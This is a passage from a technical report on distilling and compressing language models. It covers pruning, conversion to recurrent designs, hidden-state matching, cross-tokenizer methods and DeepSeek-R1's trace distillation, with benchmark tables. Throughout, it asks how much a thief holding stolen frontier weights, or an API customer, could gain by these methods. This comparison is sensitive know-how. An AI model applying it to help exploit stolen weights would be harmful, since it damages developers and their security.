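The pruned Mistral model matched its parent on these two tests and beat Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size. By the same rule of thumb, making it took about a twentieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 8B, including teacher correction and running the teacher. So an outsider with the weights and a good corpus of their own can produce a very good smaller model, at least when removing only a third of the parameters.

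The two Llama students have the same number of parameters but different strengths. The depth-pruned student runs 2.7 times as fast as its parent, compared with 1.8 times for the width-pruned one, but lost most of its ability to solve maths problems. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes a further attempt to repair the depth-pruned model with fine-tuning, after which it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on a programming test, about 49% and 34% of the original performance.

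Nvidia had more success with its own fine-tuning, which began with maths and code. Its instruction-tuned version of the same depth-pruned model scored 71.1 on GSM8K, against 83.8 for the full Llama model. Much of the damage from pruning therefore seems repairable, but repairing it requires good fine-tuning data as well as the teacher's logits.

### How long the head start lasts

The most careful study of this question is *Small LLMs* by Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026). They pruned Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 billion parameters, then trained the pruned model and a randomly initialised model of the same shape on the same text. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks of common sense, science and reading comprehension.

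| Tokens for each student | Fresh, width-pruned shape | Pruned by width | Fresh, depth-pruned shape | Pruned by depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 46.8 | 66.3 | 49.8 | 61.9 |
| 30 billion | 55.5 | 68.6 | 55.5 | 64.1 |
| 50 billion | 59.0 | 70.1 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| 250 billion | 67.4 | 71.1 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| 500 billion | 68.5 | 72.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |

The width-pruned student trained on 30 billion tokens matched a fresh student trained on 500 billion. Its lead over the fresh student narrowed from 19.5 points to 3.6 as the training runs got longer, but hardly changed between 250 and 500 billion tokens. The depth-pruned student's lead fell below 2 points.

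Xu and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker parent, which they had trained on 200 billion tokens. After 500 billion tokens, width pruning that parent gave an advantage of 1.1 points instead of 3.6. The advantage appears to last longer when the parent is well trained, which favours someone who steals a frontier model.

They also trained the fresh student on 250 billion tokens, as many as the parent and the pruned student had used together. The fresh student beat both Minitron methods, by 67.5 to 66.3 for width and 66.2 to 64.4 for depth, but two other methods that remove whole components still beat it by about a point. This comparison matters to a developer deciding whether to train a large model just to cut it down. A thief doesn't have to train the parent, so for a thief the relevant comparison gives both students equal new training.

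None of these students was trained with a teacher model. Xu and colleagues suggest that distillation after pruning could help methods like Minitron, but distillation could also help a fresh student catch up. They trained each model only once, so differences of about a point may be noise.

### How much of the teacher one can remove

The weaker parent also served for a test of deeper cuts, with 50 billion tokens for every student:

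| Parameters left, from 8 billion | Gain from depth pruning | Gain from width pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 billion | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| About 3 billion | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| About 2 billion | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.2 | +5.1 |

A student trained from scratch matches the depth-pruned model once pruning has removed about 81% of the parameters. Only 2 of the 32 layers remain at that size, which would explain why the inherited parameters no longer help. The width-pruned model of the same size still led the fresh student by 5 points, and the experiment didn't reach the point where that lead disappears.

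Krishnakumar, Sukthanker and colleagues (2025), in *Where to Begin*, made deeper cuts. They searched for good sub-networks inside Pythia models of 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, trained them further and counted the tokens needed to match the published Pythia model of similar size:

| Student's size | Reduction in tokens, ordinary training | Reduction in tokens, with distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
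| About 410 million | 1.53 times | 3.54 times |
| About 1 billion | 2.09 times | 5.11 times |
| About 2.8 billion | 9.2 times | not reported |

The smallest students keep 6% or less of the parent's parameters, but inheriting them still cuts the training text needed by about a third. Distillation more than doubles that reduction. At this level of compression, the teacher's probabilities seem to help more than its parameters, but confirming this would require training a fresh student with the same distillation.

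The ratio at which pruning stops helping depends on the method, the parent and the length of training. A 2-billion-parameter student cut from a trillion-parameter model would keep only 0.2% of the parent's parameters, so the gain over a fresh student would probably be small. Pruning in stages might preserve more of the parent's capability, but the early stages would require retraining models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which is expensive even for a short run.

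### Pruning in released models

Developers use the method for models they release. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made its 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, then using logits from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as training targets. Meta did not publish a comparison with fresh students. Nvidia's copy of the model card lists up to 9 trillion tokens of pre-training for Llama 3.2, 18 times the longest run in Xu and colleagues' study. If the small models trained on close to that many tokens, the benefit of starting from a pruned model may have largely disappeared, leaving the logits as the more important contribution.

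Nvidia's later models mostly involve shallower cuts:

- *Nemotron-H* (2025) reduced a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion. Nvidia distilled three candidate shapes on about 7 billion tokens each, then trained the best one on 63 billion more, using only forward KL on the logits.
- *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reduced a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model to 9 billion, so that it could handle 128,000 tokens of context on one GPU with 22 GiB of memory. Nvidia had trained the parent on 20 trillion tokens.
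- *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) trains a 12-billion-parameter model so that smaller working models sit inside it. Producing the whole family took 110 billion tokens, a seventh of what compressing the models one after another would need. *Star Elastic* (2026) continues this work.

In *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), Mistral cut a 24-billion-parameter parent to 14 billion parameters, then 8 billion, then 3 billion, and distilled from the original parent after each cut. It trained the models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3.

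| Test | 24B parent | 14B | 8B | 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

The smallest model lost 20 points on factual recall but beat its parent at maths. It can't have inherited that improvement from the parent's base version, so the gain must come from the new training data or the choice of teacher. Mistral found that a teacher already fine-tuned for instructions or reasoning gave better maths and coding results than the base version, even when used for the student's pre-training. So it may not matter much that a thief would probably have only the fine-tuned version.

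Mistral also tried its larger and much stronger Medium 3 model as the pre-training teacher. The students were worse than those taught by the 24-billion-parameter parent, which is further evidence of a capacity gap. The stronger teacher did help in later fine-tuning.

### Removing experts

Many of the largest open-weight models use a mixture of experts. Each layer has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small network called the router chooses a few of them for each token. These models can also be pruned by deleting whole experts.

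*REAP the Experts* (2025) ranks a model's experts by how much weight the router gives them and how large their outputs are, then deletes the lowest-ranked without retraining. GLM-4.5-Air's average score on one group of benchmarks rose from 58.0% to 58.5% with about a quarter of its experts removed, but fell to 51.5% with half removed. Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 52.2% to about 47% in both cases. Kimi K2 scored 64.0% with a quarter of its experts removed and 62.4% with half removed.

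The choice of which experts to remove matters a great deal. When the researchers removed the half of Kimi K2's experts that the router used least, the model scored 5.6%.

These are small losses for a method with no retraining, and distillation could presumably recover some of them. But Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and would still have several hundred billion with half its experts removed. Deleting experts also saves memory more than computation, because the router normally still picks the same number for each token. A thief might delete experts to fit a stolen model onto fewer GPUs, but would need other methods to get down to a few billion parameters.

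### Inherited designs and open-weight substitutes

A pruned student inherits the teacher's design along with its parameters. Minitron 4B has 4.2 billion parameters, 1.6 billion of which are in the tables for Nemotron's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, leaving 2.6 billion for everything else. Someone who wants a smaller vocabulary or a different kind of layer has to replace those parts and train them again, perhaps by matching hidden states across the two designs.

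An API customer would start from a small open-weight model instead, and Mistral's tests give an idea of how good that substitute is. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the pruned 8-billion-parameter Ministral scored 79.3 and Qwen3 8B scored 79.4. The pruned 3-billion-parameter Ministral scored 73.5, and the slightly larger Qwen3 4B scored 75.9. On MATH, the larger Ministral led its Qwen3 counterpart by 5 points and the smaller one led by almost 20.

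A student pruned from a much stronger parent might have a larger lead over open-weight models. None of these experiments tests that, because none prunes a frontier model to a few billion parameters and compares it with an open-weight model of the same size that has learned from the same teacher.

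## Llamba: matching hidden states when the student has a different design

Besides pruning a teacher, developers can reuse its parameters by converting it to a different design. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Cartesia made the Llamba models from Meta's Llama 3 by replacing its attention layers with layers that need less memory for long texts, then training the new layers to reproduce the teacher's hidden states. Matching hidden states helps a lot in such conversions, but adds much less when the student is an ordinary small model that can already learn from the teacher's logits.

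### How to compare hidden states

If two models share a vocabulary, every logit in one has a counterpart in the other. Hidden states have no such correspondence. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per token in each, while Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers. To match them, someone has to decide which layers to pair and train a matrix $W$ that converts the student's vectors to the teacher's length. If student layer $m$ is paired with teacher layer $l$, a typical loss over $n$ tokens is

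$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left\|\frac{W h^{S}_{m,t}}{\|W h^{S}_{m,t}\|}-\frac{h^{T}_{l,t}}{\|h^{T}_{l,t}\|}\right\|^2$$

where $h^S$ and $h^T$ are the hidden states of student and teacher. Dividing each vector by its length leaves only the direction to match. Guigon and colleagues needed this because Gemma 3's hidden states grow from layer to layer, so a student with fewer layers can't reach the teacher's scale.

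The choice of layers may not matter much. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that pairing layers in reverse order works about as well as pairing them in order, and that both work better than no matching. This result is odd if the student is supposed to learn the teacher's sequence of steps.

The technique goes back to FitNets, a 2015 method for image networks. In 2020, TinyBERT and MiniLM used related losses, including some on attention patterns, to compress the language model BERT.

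### Turning attention into recurrence

Llama is a Transformer whose attention layers compute a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$ for each token $t$. The output for token $t$ is a weighted sum of the values of all tokens so far, with weights that depend on how well their keys match $q_t$. The model therefore has to store a key and a value for every token it has read.

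A recurrent layer keeps a state $S_t$ of fixed size and updates it with each token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

The number $\alpha_t$ controls how quickly old information fades. Substituting the update into itself repeatedly gives

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} (\alpha_{i+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\,(k_i^{\top} q_t)\, v_i$$

This is also a weighted sum of values. The weights of either kind of layer therefore fit in a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on, and the two matrices can be compared directly. Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, built a conversion method called MOHAWK on this idea. It has three stages:

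1. Mixing: each recurrent layer learns to produce a matrix of weights close to that of the attention layer it will replace.
2. Hidden states: each recurrent layer learns to produce the same output vectors as that attention layer.
3. Outputs: the student receives the teacher's remaining parameters, and the whole network trains on the teacher's logits.

During the first two stages, each new layer gets its input from the teacher, so errors in one layer don't affect the others. The student also has as many layers as the teacher and the same width, so it doesn't need pairing or projection.

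### What each stage contributed

Bick, Li and colleagues tested the stages with Phi-1.5 as the teacher, a 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer that averages 64.9 on six tests of common sense, science and word prediction. They trained a fully recurrent student, a hybrid that kept 4 of the 24 attention layers, and a student with the teacher's design whose attention layers started from scratch. Each run used 5 billion tokens in total.

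| Stages used | Fully recurrent | Hybrid | Same design as teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states | 53.3 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| Outputs | 54.5 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Hidden states, outputs | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Mixing, hidden states, outputs | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

Matching hidden states before matching logits raised the fully recurrent student's score by 7.8 points, the hybrid student's by 2.8, and the score of the student with the teacher's design by 4.4. Matching the mixing weights first added less than a point in each case.

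This is probably because the copied parts of the network were trained to work with the vectors that the old attention layers produced. Hidden-state matching trains each new layer directly to reproduce those vectors. With logits alone, the error signal has to pass back from the final prediction through many untrained layers. A longer run on logits might close the gap, as freshly initialized students partly did with pruned ones, but this comparison stops at 5 billion tokens.

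Matching hidden states is not enough by itself, because small errors accumulate when the layers are connected. In *Stuck on "A"* (2026), a converted model with 0.6 billion parameters became much better at predicting text during this stage, but its score on the four-option exam C-Eval stayed at 25.5%, about the same as guessing.

### Llamba against its teachers

*Llamba* (Bick, Katsch and colleagues, 2025) applied all three stages to Llama models of three sizes. Training for the largest model used 0.5 billion tokens for mixing, 5 billion for hidden states and 6.5 billion for outputs. The average below covers eight tests, including MMLU.

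| Model | Training tokens | Average | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | up to 9 trillion | 55.3 | 46.0 |
| Llamba 1B | 8 billion | 53.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| Llamba 3B | 10 billion | 63.9 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 69.4 | 68.0 |
| Llamba 8B | 12 billion | 67.8 | 61.0 |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B (recurrent, no teacher) | 7.3 trillion | 67.0 | 65.0 |
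| RecurrentGemma 9B (hybrid, no teacher) | 2 trillion | 65.7 | 55.1 |

(The published average for Llamba 8B is 68.8, but its eight scores average 67.8.)

Llamba 8B roughly matches Falcon3-Mamba, which trained on about 600 times as much text. Llamba needed less text mainly because it reuses parameters that Meta had already trained. Its developers had Meta's published weights but not Meta's training data, and they used public datasets, so a thief with stolen weights could do much the same.

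The 3-billion-parameter student beat its teacher on average, probably in part because all three students finished their training on logits from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. All three lost 7 to 8 points on MMLU, and their MMLU scores improved much more slowly during training than their other scores.

Short tests like these don't reveal a more serious weakness, which is that the smaller Llamba models rarely find facts in long texts. Based on the models' dimensions, Llama 3.1 8B stores about 65,000 numbers for every token it reads, while Llamba 8B's entire state holds about 8.4 million, as much as Llama stores for 128 tokens. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested whether the smaller Llamba models could find facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions averaged 0% and 0.7%, against 92% and 94% for their teachers.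 They also scored about half as well as their teachers on maths. Llamba was trained on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, so its small state may not be the only cause of the poor results on long texts.

### Adding on-policy distillation

Raje and colleagues got much better results with a method called OPAL. They converted Qwen3-4B into a hybrid that keeps every fourth attention layer and trained it on about 3 billion tokens, a quarter of Llamba 8B's total. Hidden-state matching used 100 million of these tokens, and training on logits over fixed text used 900 million. The other 2 billion came from the student's own answers, scored by the teacher. These answers started at 512 tokens and doubled in length whenever progress stalled, up to 32,000.

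The student matched its teacher at finding hidden facts but scored lower on both math benchmarks. It scored 92.0 on MATH-500, compared with the teacher's 96.4, and 52.5 on AIME 2024, compared with the teacher's 73.8.

The remaining attention layers probably account for some of the improvement over Llamba, since they can look up any earlier token. A fairer comparison is with the hybrid in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026), which was made from the same teacher. It also kept a quarter of the attention layers and used 2.3 billion tokens, but had no on-policy stage. In Raje and colleagues' tests, it found 58% of the hidden facts. But OPAL's training prompts included artificial retrieval tasks, which gave it an advantage on this test.

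Raje and colleagues also trained copies of their own student for another 400 million tokens each. The copy trained on its own answers reached 33.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 17.5% for one trained on the teacher's answers. Errors in a recurrent state carry over to every later token, so practice at recovering from them may matter even more for a recurrent student than for an ordinary one.

With OPAL, the student's average on short tests of common sense and general knowledge fell from 68.6 to 59.6. More training might avoid such losses. *Priming* (2026) describes hybrids with 8 and 32 billion parameters that match or exceed their source models on reasoning. According to Raje and colleagues, that method needs 150 billion tokens and keeps half the attention layers.

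Conversion makes a model more efficient to run, but not smaller. OPAL's student has 4.55 billion parameters, slightly more than its teacher's 4.02 billion, but it needs about a quarter of the memory for stored context at 128,000 tokens and can generate text about twice as fast when serving many users. A thief who wanted a compact model would also have to prune it. Conversion would help less if the stolen model were already a hybrid, as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 are.

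Hidden-state matching is still part of the newest methods. In *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it before deciding which attention layers to keep. They choose the layers by training many sampled combinations against the teacher's logits, which takes less than four GPU hours for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### When hidden states help an ordinary student

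Hidden states help much less when the student has no transplanted parts. In Guigon and colleagues' pre-training experiments, the larger student reached a loss of 2.607 on held-out text with hidden states and 2.609 without them, with each method at its best settings. Hidden states helped mainly at settings where logit distillation worked badly. Guigon and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found larger gains because they tuned the logit baseline less carefully and often ignored the extra compute. Hidden states also lowered Minitron's loss by less than 1% with the best choice of layers.

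The gains are more consistent when the student contains parts of the teacher. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) built students from 9, 18 or 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, and matching hidden states as well as logits improved their HellaSwag results by 2–3%. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted Llama 3.2 3B to read individual bytes. Skipping the first stage, which aligned the new input vectors with the old ones, lowered the converted model's score on one benchmark from 70.7 to 31.2 with the same amount of training text.

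Matching hidden states can also help when teacher and student have the same design. *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a student to match the teacher's hidden states on the student's own answers. The teacher was JustRL-1.5B, and the student was the model it had been trained from. The student scored 2.7 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on the probabilities of 16 tokens per position, and trained 1.44 times as fast.

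A thief's compact student would normally have a different design from the stolen model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OPMD*, tested three such pairs on 40 problems from the AMC, an American maths competition:

| Teacher and student | On-policy logits | Direct hidden-state matching | OPMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3 | 33.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 4B after maths RL to Qwen3 1.7B | 33.1 | 29.7 | 40.2 |
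| Qwen3 4B after maths RL to Qwen2.5 3B | 38.8 | 38.9 | 41.4 |

Matching hidden states directly did worse than using logits for two pairs and about the same for the third. Shi and colleagues argue that a vector can be close to the right one and still be useless to the next layers. OPMD therefore first trains a projection that feeds the teacher's hidden states into a frozen copy of the student, so that the copy's outputs resemble the teacher's. The student then learns to produce the resulting hidden states on its own.

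This raised AMC scores by 2.7 to 7.0 points over on-policy logits, but the comparison leaves out the training that the projection needed. With the first pair, OPMD and logits also tied on AIME 2024. The best student scored 41.4 and its teacher scored 91.6, so a large gap remained even with access to hidden states.

### When teacher and student split text differently

Llamba kept Llama's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so the two models' logits referred to the same tokens. According to *ACTD* (2026), distilling between models with different tokenizers requires aligning both the vocabularies and the positions in the text.

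In the earlier example, the teacher gave "Sunday" and "Monday" 49.5% each and "blue" 1%. Suppose the student has no single token for either day and writes them as "Sun" or "Mon" followed by "day". One older method sorts both models' probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them rank by rank. Under this method, a student that gave "cat" and "dog" 49.5% each and "blue" 1% would match the teacher perfectly.

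*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) presents a better translation. As *CSD* (2026) describes it, the method gives each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that matches its beginning. "Sun" and "Mon" then get 49.5% each, and "blue" keeps its 1%. The opposite case is harder, where the student has a single token for "Sunday" but the teacher writes it as "Sun" and "day". This rule alone then gives the probability to the student's "Sun" and none to its "Sunday".

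*X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) uses an adjustable table of correspondences between the teacher's and student's vocabularies. In all four teacher-student settings, this method had the best average accuracy of the cross-tokenizer methods tested. It is still unclear how much a student loses by not sharing the teacher's vocabulary. Measuring that loss would require training otherwise identical students with each vocabulary.

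A thief may not need to translate all of the teacher's token probabilities into the student's vocabulary, because on-policy distillation works almost as well with one score per token. Two models can score the same stretch of text even if they split it differently. If the student gives "Sun" 60% and then "day" 90%, its probability for the whole word is 54%, which is comparable with the teacher's 49.5% for "Sunday". Training on hidden states is another way to avoid the translation, and Yang and colleagues used it to train a Qwen3 student from a Phi-4 teacher with a different tokenizer.

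An API customer who trains on the teacher's answers doesn't have this problem, because any tokenizer can split ordinary text. A tokenizer mismatch therefore reduces the thief's advantage over the customer.

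## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning text alone, and what is lost when an API hides it

In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into six smaller models using only text. It trained these students by SFT on about 800,000 samples, although it held R1's weights and could have matched logits or hidden states. The larger students came close to R1 at maths, and the 32-billion-parameter student did much better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with RL. This is the best evidence that someone with only text can train a very good student.

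However, the text included R1's full reasoning traces. OpenAI shows its customers only a summary of the reasoning. In an experiment OpenAI published in November 2026, a student trained on such summaries did worse on hard tasks than one trained on the full traces.

### Where R1's reasoning came from

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes how it built the teacher from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It began by applying RL directly to this base model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and software gave each one a reward for being correct and for following the required format. Training then compared the answers with each other. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

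$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model can't learn from comparing them.

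Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model wrote about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. RL included no examples of this, although DeepSeek notes that the base model had probably seen plenty of reasoning in pre-training.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples and applied RL again. It then used this intermediate model to write most of the students' training text.

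### The students and their scores

DeepSeek had the intermediate model answer each question several times and kept only correct answers. It checked many of them with simple rules and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare others with a reference answer. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the steps of the project, puts the resulting dataset at about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, which covered tasks such as writing and role-playing.

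Four students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama 3. DeepSeek trained them with SFT alone, although it expected adding RL to improve them considerably. For comparison, the table also includes OpenAI's o1-mini (a small proprietary reasoning model of the time) and DeepSeek-V3-Base after SFT on the same 800,000 samples.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
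| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, RL without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
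| DeepSeek-V3-Base, same samples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 14-billion-parameter student roughly matched o1-mini, and the two largest students beat it on all four tests.

The DeepSeek-V3-Base row helps explain what limited the students. That model was trained on the same text by the same method, and before any further RL it scored within 2 points of R1 on every test. The samples therefore contained nearly everything a large enough model needed to reach R1's level. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 5.5 points below DeepSeek-V3-Base on AIME and 9.1 below it on GPQA-Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge. These gaps must come from the students' smaller size and different pre-training. A richer signal from the teacher might have narrowed them, but a model the size of DeepSeek-V3-Base had little left to gain.

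The smallest student had far more room to improve. It scored 51 points below R1 on AIME and 49 below on LiveCodeBench, and it had not reached the limit of its size, since further RL turned it into the stronger JustRL-1.5B. So "text is enough" fits the students with 14 billion parameters or more much better than the very small ones.

### Why RL on the small model did worse

DeepSeek applied RL to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps, using maths, code and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, 25.6 points below the distilled student.

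RL depends on the model finding correct answers by itself. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%, so most groups of 16 contain no correct answer to reinforce. A model with a 30% chance would almost always get at least one. SFT on a teacher's trace avoids this because the student sees a correct solution whether or not it could have found one.

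The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which neither a customer nor a thief pays. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL can also score higher than 47. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4 on the same exam, though it started from a stronger base model and learned from examples of long reasoning before its RL. RL appears to work much better after a model has trained on good traces, and an API customer can also train on traces before RL if the API shows them.

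### What a correct-answer filter does to the teacher's probabilities

DeepSeek's filter also gave the text an advantage over the raw probabilities. For a single question, let $p_T$ be the teacher's distribution and $q$ the distribution of the answers that pass the filter. By Bayes' rule, the probability of token $a$ after context $c$ in the filtered text is

$$q(a \mid c) = p_T(a \mid c)\,\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid c, a)}{P(\text{correct} \mid c)}$$

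Tokens that tend to lead to correct answers become more common after filtering, and tokens that tend to lead to mistakes become rarer.

Suppose a teacher starts a problem with algebra 60% of the time and with a diagram 40% of the time. Algebra works in 30% of cases and the diagram in 90%, so 54% of the teacher's solutions are correct. Of the correct solutions, one-third start with algebra and two-thirds with a diagram. A student trained on the text of the correct solutions learns to prefer the diagram, whereas a student that matches the teacher's logits at the choice of method learns to prefer algebra, even if it trains on the same solutions.

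This may be another reason why probabilities added so little to fixed text in the earlier tests, although few of those tests filtered for correctness. A thief could filter too, and could correct the logits by estimating how often each continuation succeeds. But that correction takes many more samples, and most of the benefit then comes from checking answers, which a customer can also do.

### Text was the convenient choice

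DeepSeek never published a comparison between distilling from R1's text and distilling from its probabilities, and it had practical reasons to avoid logits. Its decision to use text therefore doesn't prove that the probabilities would have been useless.

The most obvious obstacle is vocabulary. DeepSeek-V3 has about 129,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 about 152,000 and Llama 3 about 128,000, and the three tokenizers split text differently. DeepSeek would have had to translate R1's probabilities twice, once for each family of students, and the better translation methods came later. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the students also have standard dense designs, so DeepSeek couldn't easily have matched R1's mixture-of-experts layers to theirs.

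DeepSeek also already had the text, because it had made the 800,000 samples to train R1 itself. Reusing them cost nothing extra.

Storage was probably a smaller obstacle. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled 4 billion tokens. Storing every logit at two bytes each would have taken about a petabyte, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the text. Keeping only the top 128 logits per token would have cut this to about 3 terabytes, which a company of DeepSeek's size could easily store.

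Qwen's later experiment is better evidence on whether probabilities would have helped. After training on text alone, its 8-billion-parameter student was about as good at AIME 2024 as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter one. From there, RL improved it about two-thirds as much as on-policy distillation did. So DeepSeek's students would probably have improved with R1's scores on their own answers, but a customer who saw only R1's text could have got much of that improvement through RL.

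### Why imitation looked like a dead end in 2023

Two years earlier, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) had reached a much gloomier conclusion about training on another model's text. The experiments fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. People hired to compare the answers were impressed at first. The fine-tuned models had picked up ChatGPT's style and followed instructions better, but they had improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. On tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well, adding more of it did little to close the gap with ChatGPT, and a stronger base model helped more.

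That finding was reasonable at the time, and it is still true that a small model can't acquire a large model's factual knowledge from a few hundred thousand conversations. But R1's students improved at coding and problem solving, the abilities that imitation had failed to transfer.

The biggest change was probably in the teacher's text. ChatGPT in early 2023 usually gave an answer with a short explanation, while R1 wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning, including false starts and checks. *Distilling the Essence* (2025) tested whether the prompt, the reasoning trace or the final answer in a training example does most to pass on reasoning ability, and found that including the trace mattered most.

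For example, 37 × 48 is 1,776. A student trained on only the answer has to learn to do the whole multiplication before it writes the first digit. A student trained on a reasoning trace can learn to work out 37 × 50 = 1,850 and 37 × 2 = 74, then subtract to get 1,776. Each step is easy, and the student can read its earlier results instead of holding them all in its hidden states.

More formally, let $x$ be the question, $z$ the trace and $y$ the answer. SFT with the trace raises

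$$\log p_S(z \mid x) + \log p_S(y \mid x, z)$$

so the student learns both to write useful working and to use it. SFT on answers alone raises only $\log p_S(y \mid x)$, which gives no hint of what $z$ should be. RL with an answer checker can discover a good $z$ by trial and error, but the student has to stumble on it first.

Wider use of automatic checking also improved teacher models. R1 learned to reason from problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek could use the same checks to remove bad samples. The imitation researchers mostly copied open-ended conversation, where a confident wrong answer is hard to detect.

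Base models had improved too. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the best available to many researchers in early 2023, was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, while Qwen2.5 was trained on up to 18 trillion. DeepSeek argues that pre-training on a lot of maths and code lets a model generate plausible solutions, which later training can select and strengthen. It also found that some web pages in its pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so even a model that nobody deliberately distilled may have learned a little from another developer's system.

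No experiment here separates the effects of traces, checks and better base models. The R1 students also trained on more than 25 times as much text as the 2023 researchers had, again assuming 5,000 tokens per sample. But more text of the old kind had not helped in 2023, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### How far more traces go

Other researchers have since published their own datasets and tested how best to build them. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to select questions and generate answers, which led to a dataset of 1.2 million examples in maths, code and science. The researchers used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B as the teacher.

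Performance improved as the dataset grew, up to the full 1.2 million examples. The finished student scored 53% on AIME 2025 (15.3 points higher than DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student), 51% on LiveCodeBench (17.2 points higher) and 54% on GPQA-Diamond (20.5 points higher). DeepSeek's student therefore scored only about 33% on GPQA-Diamond in these tests, whereas DeepSeek reported 49.1%, so a large part of the GPQA-Diamond gain may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test. The dataset was only 50% larger than DeepSeek's, so better questions and a different teacher probably account for much of the improvement.

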